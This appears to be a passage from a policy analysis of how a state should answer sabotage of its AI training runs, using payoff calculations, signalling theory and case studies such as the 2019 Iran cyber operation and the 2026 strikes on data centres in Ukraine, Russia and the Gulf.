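A can compare its options by estimating the payoff of each one. Let *p* be A's confidence that B is guilty, *V* the benefit of the response if B is guilty, *W* the cost if B is innocent, and *c* the expected cost of escalation, which A pays in either case. The expected payoff is

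*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *W* − *c*

and it is positive when

*p* > (*W* + *c*) / (*V* + *W*)

Suppose a limited military strike on the building the intruders used has *V* = 10, *W* = 20 and *c* = 2. Then A needs to be more than 22/30, or 73%, sure of B's guilt. For sanctions with *V* = 4, *W* = 3 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 3.2/7, or 46%. The table adds invented values for the other options. The units measure value to A and are not the units used earlier for B's gains and losses. The last two columns use the unrounded values of the 82.4% and 66.7% probabilities.

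| Response | *V* | *W* | *c* | Confidence needed | Payoff at 82% | Payoff at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 17% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Public blame | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 55% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Indictment | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 46% | **2.6** | **1.5** |
| Cyber disruption | 5 | 6 | 0.8 | 62% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Retaliation in kind | 6 | 10 | 1.5 | 72% | 1.7 | −0.8 |
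| Limited strike | 10 | 20 | 2 | 73% | **2.7** | −2.0 |

When A is 82% sure, the strike is slightly better than sanctions. At 67% it is the worst choice in the table, and sanctions are still the best. The strike overtakes sanctions only at about 82%, so its lead depends on whether analysts correctly judged how easy B's methods are to copy. If the strike's escalation cost doubles to 4, its payoff falls to 0.7 at 82% and −4 at 67%, and sanctions have the higher payoff at both.

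The escalation cost is also the number A knows least about. If the strike carries a 0.2% chance of a war in which A would lose 1,000 units, then *c* = 2. If the chance is 0.4%, then *c* = 4. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a 0.2% risk of war from a 0.4% risk, but that difference changes which option looks best.

The calculation also assumes that A must choose now. If A could learn for certain who was responsible before acting, and struck only if B was guilty, the strike's expected payoff would rise from 2.7 to 6.6. A will not get certainty, but even partial evidence could be worth much more than the current 0.1 difference between the strike and sanctions. A loses less by imposing sanctions early than by striking early, because it can lift sanctions if the evidence changes.

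A can also combine the options, and a mild response may provide evidence to support a more severe one. Suppose A privately warns B, and servers the intruder used elsewhere go offline within a day. If that is 50% likely when B is guilty and 10% likely when B is innocent, A's confidence that B is guilty rises from 67% to 91%. A guilty B may foresee this and leave the servers running, so their continued activity would not clear B.

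The value of *p* has to match the act that A is punishing. A is 82% sure that B corrupted the training run, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone took the weights. If there is also an 82% chance that B was behind any theft, the chance that B stole the weights is about 33%, which is below the threshold for sanctions. A should therefore base its sanctions on the corruption, which it knows happened.

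Finally, *V* combines effects that A can measure, such as B's lost trade, with effects that it can only guess at, such as whether C will hold back. *V* is lower if B acted out of fear and sees the punishment as proof that A is hostile. If A punishes B for something C did, the damage may go beyond *W*, because C learns that it can attack under cover of B's reputation. Doing nothing scores zero in this calculation, but it may encourage the next attack.

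### In kind or in another domain

Retaliation in kind has the advantage that both governments can compare it with the original act. If B's attack delayed A by ten weeks and A's response delays B by ten weeks, B can see that A was trying to match the damage. A trade restriction is much harder to compare with a corrupted training run, and B may see it as an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

But A, as the leader, has more to lose than B in an exchange of sabotage. Its training runs are more valuable, and B may care less about a delay to its own run if it already has a copy of A's model. If A and B each lose ten weeks, C gains ten weeks on both. A would also find it harder to persuade other countries that sabotaging training runs is unacceptable.

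Responding in another domain lets A use its strengths, which for the United States are finance and control over advanced chips. B can do the same. China's strongest reply to chip controls is to restrict minerals that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. After the November rule, Beijing threatened countermeasures while asking for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought China was ready to answer further restrictions in kind, though the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, gave both countries a reason to be careful.

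A should therefore find out what it buys from B before restricting exports to B. If A's chip industry depends on one mineral that B controls, a stockpile may make A's threats more credible than a longer list of sanctions would. A should also say which act the sanctions respond to and what would end them, so that B does not mistake them for a general economic attack.

### Secret or open

A secret response makes it easier for B to let the matter drop, because B's leaders do not have to explain to their public why they did not retaliate. It also lets A avoid showing its evidence. Obama said in December 2016 that some of the American response to Russia would be public and some would not.

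But B has to recognise a secret response as retaliation. Suppose A quietly corrupts one of B's training runs. B's engineers will probably blame faulty chips or bad data, and B's leaders will learn nothing about the consequences of attacking A. If they do find the sabotage, they may mistake it for a new attack. A could tell them privately what it did and why, but that would reveal its access to B's systems. The same problem arose in the Sony case. North Korea's internet failed for several hours in December 2014, and Washington did not say whether it was responsible. Security researchers thought amateur hackers could have done it, so other governments could learn nothing from it.

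Secrecy has another drawback when private companies carry out the response. The September advisory suggested that AI developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a distiller's training data at little expense and without breaking into anyone's network. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

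An open response can influence C and reassure A's allies. It also pressures B to answer publicly and commits A to an accusation that may be wrong. A can announce the sanctions and the act they punish while keeping secret its intelligence sources and any disruption of the attackers' servers. It should assume that the secret part may come out, since newspapers reported the operation against the Internet Research Agency less than four months after it happened.

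### What A should do

On these estimates, A should send B a private warning as soon as it has secured its evidence. On the date it set for a decision, it should impose sanctions on the organisations in B that it links to the corrupted run, and restrict sales of the chips B would need to run a stolen model at scale. Sanctions are the best lawful choice at both 82% and 67%, so A does not have to settle the argument about imitation first. It can reserve cyber disruption for servers that are still attacking it, and it has no good reason to sabotage B's training.

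The response may be too weak. Suppose B gains 50 units from each theft, loses 100 when sanctioned, and expects A to catch and punish 30% of thefts. B then expects to lose 30 units per theft, which is less than it gains, so it will probably steal again. A would see new intrusions continue at a steady rate, or B's companies treat sanctions as an ordinary business expense. A would then need better detection or a heavier penalty.

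A may also choose a response because it is ready and looks firm. One warning sign is that ministers cannot say what B would have to do for the sanctions to end. Another is that agencies propose the same measures whether the culprit is B, C or a criminal gang. Sanctions on a country's banks have little effect on a gang that keeps its money elsewhere, and an arrest warrant would worry a hacker who travels abroad much more than it would a government.

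## Using limited force as a signal

In A's calculation, a small military strike was slightly better than sanctions at 82% confidence. If A destroyed the server building that B's intruders had worked from, B's intelligence service would rent another one, so the damage itself would achieve little. The strike would be worth its risks only if B's leaders concluded that A could find the people responsible, was willing to use force against them, and had held back much more force.

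### Force as bargaining

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys something directly, from coercion, which hurts an opponent so that it will change its behaviour to avoid being hurt again. If state A bombed every training site in state B, it would be using brute force, because the attack would slow B's programme whatever B decided to do. Destroying one building as a warning would be coercion. This works only if B expects worse to follow and believes it can avoid it, so the threat of further harm matters more than the damage already done.

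Iran achieved a similar effect with an announcement in March 2026. After an attack on Bank Sepah, a state bank in Tehran, a military spokesman threatened banks linked to the United States and Israel and told people in the region to stay a kilometre away from banks. Citigroup and Standard Chartered began evacuating their Dubai offices and HSBC closed its branches in Qatar, according to w.media's *Bank data center targeted in Iran* (2026).

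Schelling also argued that enemies who are not negotiating can settle where to stop by looking for conspicuous limits, such as a river, a border or a class of weapon. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas allowing a little gas would require them to agree on how much. Similarly, two states can both see the difference between attacking no data centres and attacking one, but after the first attack there is no obvious place to stop.

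Schelling thought that a reprisal should fit the offence so that the opponent connects the two. One of his examples was the American bombing of North Vietnamese torpedo boat bases in August 1964, after reports that such boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. He noted that the bombing was widely judged fitting. But the second reported attack, which triggered the bombing, almost certainly never happened, and within a year the United States was fighting a ground war in Vietnam. The reprisal closely matched the reported offence, but it neither corrected the false report nor stopped North Vietnam.

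### Sunk costs and tied hands

B cannot see directly whether A is willing to fight, and even a government that would never fight wants to look willing. B can therefore learn about A's willingness from a signal only if an unwilling government would not have sent it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon examined two ways to send such a signal.

Suppose state A is either determined or hesitant, and state B does not know which. Getting B to leave A's AI developer alone is worth 25 units to a determined A and 10 to a hesitant one. Either type of A would lose 15 units in a serious fight. A determined A would therefore fight if it had to, ending up 10 units ahead, while a hesitant A would not, because it would end up 5 units behind.

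A state sinks costs when it pays for a signal immediately and cannot get the money back, for example by mobilising troops. If a signal that cost 5 units could persuade B to stop, even a hesitant A would pay 5 to gain 10, so B would learn nothing from it. If the signal cost 11, only a determined A would pay. If B then stopped, A would end up 14 units ahead, more than the 10 it would get by fighting.

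A state ties its hands when it does something, such as making a public promise, that does it little harm now but would hurt it if it later backed down. If A's leaders would lose 8 units in reputation by breaking the promise, even a hesitant A would rather fight and lose 5. B then has to take the promise seriously whichever kind of A it faces. A loses nothing if B holds back, but if B attacks anyway, a hesitant A ends up in a fight it didn't want. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

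Real leaders sometimes bluff, although leaders in Fearon's model do not. A leader may also accept the consequences of not following through on a threat, as President Obama did with his red line in Syria.

A small strike does a little of both, since the missiles are a sunk cost and a government that has publicly used force once will look foolish if it ignores the next attack. But a hesitant A would also be willing to strike an empty building. If the missiles cost A 1 unit and the strike carries the 0.2% chance of a 1,000-unit war assumed earlier, the expected cost is 3 units, which a hesitant A would accept to gain 10. The strike would show A's determination only if the chance of war exceeded 0.9%.

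The safer A makes a strike, the less B learns from it about A's resolve. Schelling accepted this and argued that a state can show resolve by deliberately creating some risk that events will slip out of both sides' control. A government protecting a training run should be much more reluctant to take that risk than one protecting its territory.

A cheap strike can still prove ability. If B thought the location of its hackers was secret, it learns that A can find them when A hits the right building. To show willingness, A has to rely mainly on its public statements afterwards.

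### When restraint looks like weakness

B may also conclude that A struck a small target because it was afraid to strike a larger one. Whether B concludes this depends on how it expected a weak government to act.

Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be determined or hesitant, and that a determined A would respond with a small strike 40% of the time and with something bigger otherwise. If B expects a hesitant A to carry out a small strike only 20% of the time and otherwise do nothing, a small strike raises B's belief that A is determined from 50% to 67%. But B may think that hesitant governments like to carry out small strikes to satisfy their voters. If it expects a hesitant A to do so 70% of the time, the same strike lowers its belief to 36%.

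A can keep a limited strike from looking weak by choosing a target that is hard to reach, keeping larger forces visibly ready, or saying that it chose the limit and could have done more. Any of these may alarm B if it attacked out of fear, because it already suspects that A wants to dominate it and may take the strike as the start of a campaign to disarm it. If B attacked for gain, the greater danger is that A looks weak. A therefore needs to judge B's motive before deciding how much strength to show alongside the strike.

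### Making the limit visible

The case for force is stronger in the earlier example, where a drone destroys the transformer outside A's training site, than in the intrusion. Suppose A recovers the drone, traces it to a launch site in B and, relying on the American view of self-defence, decides to destroy that site. A's planners then have to make the strike look as small to B as it does to them.

State A should choose a target that State B will connect with its own attack, ideally the launch site. It should avoid radar, command posts and anything near B's nuclear weapons. Air forces normally destroy radar to clear the way for more aircraft, so hitting it would give B good reason to expect a larger attack. With the radar intact, A may have to use missiles fired from a distance, even if aircraft would be more accurate.

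B has to be able to judge the scale of the attack by counting the strikes. It is easier for B to tell that an attack is over after one two-minute salvo than after three salvos spread over a night, even if the three do less damage. B's officers will be working from incomplete reports, and each new explosion will restart their argument about whether the attack has ended.

A warning a few hours ahead saves lives and shows that A does not want a wider fight. It also gives B time to move its drones and prepare its defences, so A gives up much of the military effect.

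Casualties probably matter most, because deaths put B's leaders under pressure to retaliate, while a damaged building may not. A can strike at night, when the site is nearly empty, but it cannot control who is there.

Finally, A should say what it hit, which act it was answering, that the operation is over and what would lead it to strike again. A should write this statement before the launch, so that B's leaders can hear it before they choose a reply. It should use the same words privately and publicly, because if the private message is milder, B has to guess which to believe.

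### Two earlier signals with known endings

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then cancelled them, saying that they might have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The same day US Cyber Command attacked the computers of an Iranian intelligence group. In August, American officials told The New York Times that the operation had wiped a database the Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran had not stepped up its own cyberattacks in response.

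The operation hurt nobody and did not lead to war, but it was a poor signal. Washington did not officially claim it, and Iran's telecommunications minister said that American cyberattacks had failed, so neither government had to do anything more. Iran seized a British-flagged tanker in July, and in September the United States blamed Iran for a major attack on Saudi oil plants. The operation may have made some attacks on tankers harder to plan, but there is little sign that it affected Iran's willingness to use force.

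The calm reaction fits the results of survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. If leaders think the same way, cyber operations are among the safest forms of limited force but also among the least convincing signals.

Iran's signal in June 2025 was much more open. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice through diplomatic channels. The Americans had moved aircraft away, and Qatar had closed its airspace. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, and that the base was far from homes. Defenders shot down nearly all the missiles, but one damaged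 a communications dome. Nobody died.

Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel within hours. Iran's signal was close to ideal, with a related military target, a number anyone could compare, a warning and a clear statement. Iran's choice made it easy for Trump to stop, but it was not the only reason the fighting ended. The United States had already hit its targets and said it did not want a longer war.

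Trump also called the Iranian attack "very weak", and eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The second war had other causes, including Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran's restraint may not have invited it. Still, the case shows that a strike can help to end one exchange without deterring the next, since a government that announces its attack in advance and lets the enemy shoot down the missiles mainly shows that it wants to stop fighting.

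### Russia, Ukraine and the data centres

For most of their war, Russia and Ukraine seem to have left each other's data centres alone. A Russian pro-war blogger called this an "informal red line", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. One blogger's account is weak evidence that the two governments had an understanding, but it fits Schelling's idea of a limit that doesn't have to be negotiated.

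Russia first struck Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On 23 September, a strike on a Kyiv data centre cut off the internet for about 100,000 households. Two days later, Russia hit a Datagroup site, but the company kept its services running from backups. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that a strike on 26 September forced the company Cosmonova to shut down its data centre and interrupted several television channels.

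Russia's Defence Ministry said that the data centres handled intelligence for the Ukrainian army. The next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!". The post suggested that Russia wanted to make life harder for everyone who used the internet, not just the army, so Ukraine had little reason to treat the campaign as limited.

Ukraine began its answer on 8 October.

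| Date | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex data centre at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow | Site shut down; outages at banks, Russian Railways and many shops |
| 9 October | Yandex data centre in the Kaluga region, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts | Partly out of action; the governor reported nine injured |
| Between 8 and 18 October | A third Yandex data centre | Further disruption to payments, banking and online services |
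| 14 October | Unfinished Sberbank data centre at Balakovo | The bank said its services ran normally |
| 18 October | VK data centre in the Leningrad region | VK said its services still worked, but users reported problems |

President Zelensky said after the first strike that Ukraine always responds in "mirror-like fashion", and the next day he described the Kaluga strike as tit for tat. Ukraine matched the type of target but not the amount of damage. The facilities it hit held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, and repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex said it had recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and lost the rest permanently. Some experts quoted by Euronews expected recovery to take months or even years.

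Russia's data centres were more exposed than Ukraine's. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex Ukraine, estimated that about 80% of them are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's are more scattered. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thought that Russia would have to keep striking about a hundred sites to seriously affect Ukraine's internet. If each side had struck the same number of sites, the strikes would therefore have harmed Russia more.

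The limit on Ukraine's side was also unclear. After the Sberbank strike, Fire Point, the company that makes the drones, asked on social media whether anyone had thought it would end with Yandex. Zelensky suggested that Ukraine would stop if Russia did, but Fire Point's post suggested that more targets were coming anyway. Both messages may have been useful to Ukraine, but Fire Point's would have been little help to a Russian official looking for a way to stop.

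### Did the mirror response deter Russia?

Ukraine's first strike on Yandex did not stop the Russian strikes. On 2 December, 55 days later, Russia's Defence Ministry said its drones had hit a regional data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, according to TASS's *Russian strikes hit Ukrainian data center, logistics hubs, locomotive*.

Russia's visible reaction was defensive. Its digital minister discussed defending data centres with the Defence Ministry, and a regional governor suggested putting them in disused mines and quarries. On 2 November President Putin signed a decree requiring private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity, which the state can requisition within 24 hours. Companies looked for space abroad, especially in Kazakhstan, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. Russia would have had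 less need for these measures if it had expected to restore the old limit.

Bendett thought the Russians had not expected Ukraine to go so far so fast. If they had only misjudged Ukraine's response, they should have stopped once they saw it. Tetiana Trach, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, offered a better explanation. Russia's offensives in 2026 had failed, Moscow wanted new ways to pressure Ukraine, and it appeared willing to accept the risk to its own data centres.

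Even so, Ukraine's response may have had some deterrent effect. Russia might have struck more often, or chosen larger targets, if Ukraine had done nothing. Fewer strikes would not prove that deterrence worked, because Russia might have run out of easy targets and Ukraine was moving equipment underground. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know what Russia had planned before 8 October and what it cancelled afterwards.

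The war shows that cheap drones can repeatedly reach large data centres in a heavily defended country, and that repairs take months. It also shows that retaliating in kind does not automatically restore a limit the other side has broken, even when that side is more vulnerable.

The war between Russia and Ukraine is poor evidence about what would deter an attack in peacetime. The two countries were already bombing each other's refineries, power stations and warehouses, so attacking data centres as well changed their relations very little. A state that struck a rival's training site in peacetime would risk starting a war, so the threat of a response could matter much more. The war is also weak evidence about frontier AI. Most of the affected customers used the data centres for banking, navigation or shopping, and Ukraine was trying to damage Russia's economy as well as influence its choices.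 Yandex trained its AI model on supercomputers at some of these sites, but it was not close to a decisive lead over anyone.

### Iran, the United States and the Gulf

The exchange in the Gulf was even harder to interpret. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres of this kind in a military operation.

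RUSI thinks that Iran probably did not know whether the sites did any military work, so Iran cannot have been confident that hitting them would weaken its enemies' forces. It could still impose costs on Gulf governments and American investors, and send a message to everyone who supported American military power. Amazon could move its customers' work elsewhere and the Emirates could complain to Washington, but neither could end the war. Iran also did not offer to spare data centres in return for anything specific.

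RUSI considers it largely irrelevant to the strategy whether Iran's leaders ordered the strikes or a local commander acted alone, but the difference is important if the strikes are read as a signal. If a commander chose the target, the strike is evidence of that commander's judgement and of weak control, and an opponent would be wrong to take it as an offer or a threat from Tehran.

Goldman reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (CNN) that the United States then struck an Iranian data centre in response, but does not identify the site. Noon Post's *Billions Under Fire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Israel and the United States hit two data centres in Tehran in the early weeks of the war, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports that both sides struck commercial data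 centres, including in Iran. The claim that data centres in Iran were struck is therefore well supported, but the details of the strikes are not.

One of the sites may have been Bank Sepah's. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike hit the bank's data centre on 11 March while it was processing soldiers' pay. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), cited an Iranian agency that described the building as administrative. Iran blamed the United States and Israel and said they were forcing it to attack economic targets. If this was the American reply to the 1 March strikes on Amazon, each side thought it was answering the other. A reply cannot settle an exchange if the opponent takes it for a new offence, and the Iranian spokesman did not treat this attack as repayment.

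In April Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's government called the claim false (China Daily, 2026). Such a claim may impress people in Iran, but the Americans could check it. A government they catch inventing a strike will find it harder to convince them about the next one.

The two countries agreed a ceasefire in June, but it collapsed in July and Iran then attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites again. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a conflict-monitoring organisation, recorded strikes at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICT Business. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard said it had fired several cruise missiles and destroyed its target, but nobody could immediately verify this (Altawell 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images later showed damage at both places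 (OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*).

Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since April, so the July strikes interrupted very little. Iran may have chosen the sites as a restrained way to answer American attacks, or because they were easy to hit and would look impressive in a satellite photograph. Its explanations did not make its motive clear. According to Goldman, Iran said it struck because Amazon supported American military intelligence, while Tom's Hardware reports that state media presented the strike as a response to alleged American attacks on a nuclear plant under construction. An American official could conclude from the first reason that Amazon should drop its military contracts, and from the second that the United States should not attack nuclear plants.

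The clearest effects were on third parties. In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its three zones in the Emirates. The Emirates were considering spreading a major AI project over several places and putting parts of it underground, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The United States has kept striking Iranian targets from time to time since the summer, in operations that Washington calls limited or defensive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

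Those operations make it unclear when Iran would carry out a threat that its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has made twice this autumn. In October, in Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), he threatened American technology sites across the region. In an interview that CNN published on 29 November, he gave a similar warning and singled out data centres still under construction. He said Iran would act if the United States resumed the war, but the United States is already striking Iran occasionally, and Iran has not said how large an attack would meet that condition.

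Rezaei also promised an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, analysts consulted by CNN thought that Iran could seriously damage Gulf economies but that the evidence did not support a general collapse of American markets. The exaggeration may weaken a threat that was otherwise believable, because Iran has already hit data centres and the Gulf states have about 115 of them.

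An unfinished site is a somewhat attractive target for limited force because it is expensive and no hospital or bank depends on it yet. Ukraine's strike on the Sberbank site did not interrupt the bank's services. But builders work at unfinished sites during the day, and investors may react more strongly than the owner's government.

### Comparing the four signals

The table sets the two older cases beside the two from 2026.

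| | US cyber operation, June 2019 | Iran at Al Udeid, June 2025 | Ukraine, October 2026 | Iran in Bahrain, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Computers used to plan attacks on tankers | The American air base | Commercial data centres | Amazon sites already out of service |
| Scale | One operation | One salvo of 14 missiles | Five sites in 11 days | Three strikes in a week |
| Warning | None known | Hours ahead | None known | General threats since March |
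| Casualties | None known | None | At least nine injured | No reliable figure |
| Statement | Leaks to newspapers | One official account, with the number explained | A mirror response, but the drone maker hinted at more | Two different reasons |
| What followed | No direct reply; attacks in the Gulf continued | Ceasefire within a day; a new war eight months later | Russian strikes continued to at least 2 December | American strikes continued |

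Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Only one was quickly followed by a halt, and it was also the only one in which the attacker gave notice, stopped after one salvo and faced an opponent that already wanted the fighting to end. Governments choose careful signals when they want a crisis to end, so some of the signals' apparent success comes from the circumstances in which they are sent.

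### Judging a signal before sending it

A's leaders could put a proposed strike through these questions:

1. How sure are we that B did it, and would we still defend the strike if the answer turned out to be C?
2. What exactly should B's leaders do or stop doing afterwards?
3. Will they connect the target with their own act, without our having to explain?
4. How will they know within an hour that the strike is over?
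5. Would a government that was bluffing have done the same thing?
6. What will we do if it kills twenty people by mistake?
7. Have we prepared for B's reply without moving forces in a way that looks like preparation for a larger attack?
8. What will C, our allies and any country we fly over conclude?

The strike on the server building fails the first question, because A is between 67% and 82% sure that B was responsible and has no legal case for force anyway. It also does badly on the third, because B may not know that A has discovered the corrupted run, or may sincerely believe that the hackers in the building were not involved. The strike on the drone's launch site does much better. It is weakest on the fifth question, because a bluffing government might well destroy an empty launch site.

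A signal can fail even if A has good answers to all eight, and A needs to notice quickly when it does.

| How the signal fails | Where it has happened or could happen | What A would see |
|---|---|---|
| B can ignore it | Iran after the 2019 cyber operation | B denies that anything happened, and its attacks continue at the same rate |
| B takes it for weakness | Possibly the United States after Al Udeid | B mocks the strike, or its next attack is larger |
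| B takes it for the start of a war | A strike on radar or near nuclear weapons | B disperses its aircraft or moves its leaders to shelters |
| B hears several messages | Ukraine and Fire Point; Iran in July 2026 | B's officials quote someone other than A's leaders |
| The limit keeps moving | Yandex, then Sberbank, then VK | A's planners propose a new kind of target each week |
| A answers an attack that B did not carry out | The Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, where the second attack almost certainly never happened | B asks for evidence and offers to help find out what happened |

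Accidents are harder to plan for, because they can happen on either side and after the signal has succeeded. In January 2020 Iran answered the American killing of its general Qassem Soleimani by firing missiles at Al Asad, an American base in Iraq, after warning the Iraqi government. Nobody died at the base, although doctors later diagnosed more than a hundred American soldiers with brain injuries. Trump chose not to retaliate. Hours after the launch, Iranian air defence crews expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a missile as it left Tehran and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

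## Ending the exchange

An exchange of attacks ends when neither government wants to attack again and each believes the other doesn't either. That belief is often harder to establish than the wish to stop. Iran had already finished its 2020 attack on Al Asad when its air defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

### How exchanges stop

The simplest way to end an exchange is for one side to declare that it has achieved its aim. Hours after Iranian missiles hit Al Asad, Iran's foreign minister announced that Iran had "concluded" its response, and Trump said the same day that Iran appeared to be standing down. The aim has to be modest enough to achieve. A can plausibly say that it set out to punish B for corrupting a training run and has done so, but it could not plausibly say that it has recovered stolen weights.

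Declaring that a strike was limited won't end an exchange if the opponent still thinks it must retaliate. In May 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan that it linked to a militant attack. It called the strikes measured and said it had avoided military facilities. Pakistan retaliated anyway, and the two countries fought for three more days.

Governments also tend to count their own losses more fully than their opponent's. Suppose A and B have each lost 10 units, and each counts all of its own losses but only 60% of the other's. Each thinks it has lost 10 and inflicted 6. To feel even, A would have to do about 7 more units of damage, after which B would think it had lost 17 and inflicted 6. A government that has announced a specific aim can stop even if it thinks it has lost more than it inflicted.

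Both sides can also keep the matter secret. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson explains why enemies sometimes cooperate to do this. Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea from 1950, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, but officials in Washington said nothing because they feared public demands to widen the war. Carson argues that secrecy spares leaders this pressure at home. By hiding an operation, a government also signals to the other side that it wants to keep the conflict limited. This can work even after journalists have guessed the truth, as long as neither government confirms it.

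An intrusion into an AI developer suits this approach because it causes no visible damage. But both the government and the company would have to keep it secret, and American rules generally require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay for national security reasons.

A third party can help when neither government wants the humiliation of conceding first. The fighting between India and Pakistan ended on 10 May 2025 after American officials called both governments. India insists that the two armies settled it directly, so a mediator can be useful even to a government that denies needing one. In a dispute over AI, a neutral country could examine A's logs in confidence and question B. Mediation breaks down if one side distrusts the mediator or uses the talks to gain time. For example,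 B could use three weeks of talks to move a stolen model to machines unknown to A.

Finally, the two sides can agree to leave a class of targets alone. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several crises. Russia and Ukraine's 30-day agreement in March 2025 to stop striking energy sites was much less successful, and each side soon accused the other of breaking it. India and Pakistan, by contrast, made their agreement in peacetime, and it covered a small number of sites that neither had attacked.

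A and B could list their largest training sites in the same way. Missile strikes that broke the agreement would be easy to detect, but data corruption would be very hard to detect. A RAND report on US-China rivalry still recommends seeking limits on cyber competition, and argues that both public accords and private understandings can change China's behaviour. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking supports this, though China's restraint did not last.

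### Whether cyberattacks lead to armed conflict

Most of the evidence suggests that cyber exchanges don't usually grow into armed ones, so A would probably have time to try these measures. In Kreps and Schneider's survey experiments, Americans were more reluctant to retaliate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was the same. That reluctance would give a president some room to hold back, but survey respondents have much less at stake than leaders in a crisis.

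Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan reach a similar conclusion from real events in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), arguing that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. Access to a network takes time to gain and is easy to lose, the effects are uncertain and usually limited, and the agencies that run the operations prefer to stay hidden. A government that wants to hit back hard at short notice may have nothing ready. The Lonergans examined American relations with rivals such as Russia, China and Iran, and found that cyber operations rarely led to anything more violent. They also think such operations can help calm a crisis by letting a government act without killing anyone. The American operation against Iran in June 2019 fits this description.

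States have occasionally used force against hackers. An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, in 2015, and in May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. In both cases the two sides were already fighting.

This record is reassuring about ordinary hacking, but none of these operations threatened to decide which of two countries would lead in a technology that both thought vital to their survival. The reasons for restraint may also weaken. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If AI agents can break into a well-protected network in a day, governments will more often have a cyber response ready while their leaders are still angry.

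### What the exercises found

No crisis over frontier AI has happened yet, so researchers simulate one. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council. They receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI is heading, and have to recommend a response in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser.

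RAND ran the scenario about rogue AI agents four times, and a main lesson was that the government needs a response plan before a crisis. RAND reports that in another scenario, Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive American response. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's theory that the risk of preventive attack depends heavily on how quickly leaders expect AGI to deliver power.

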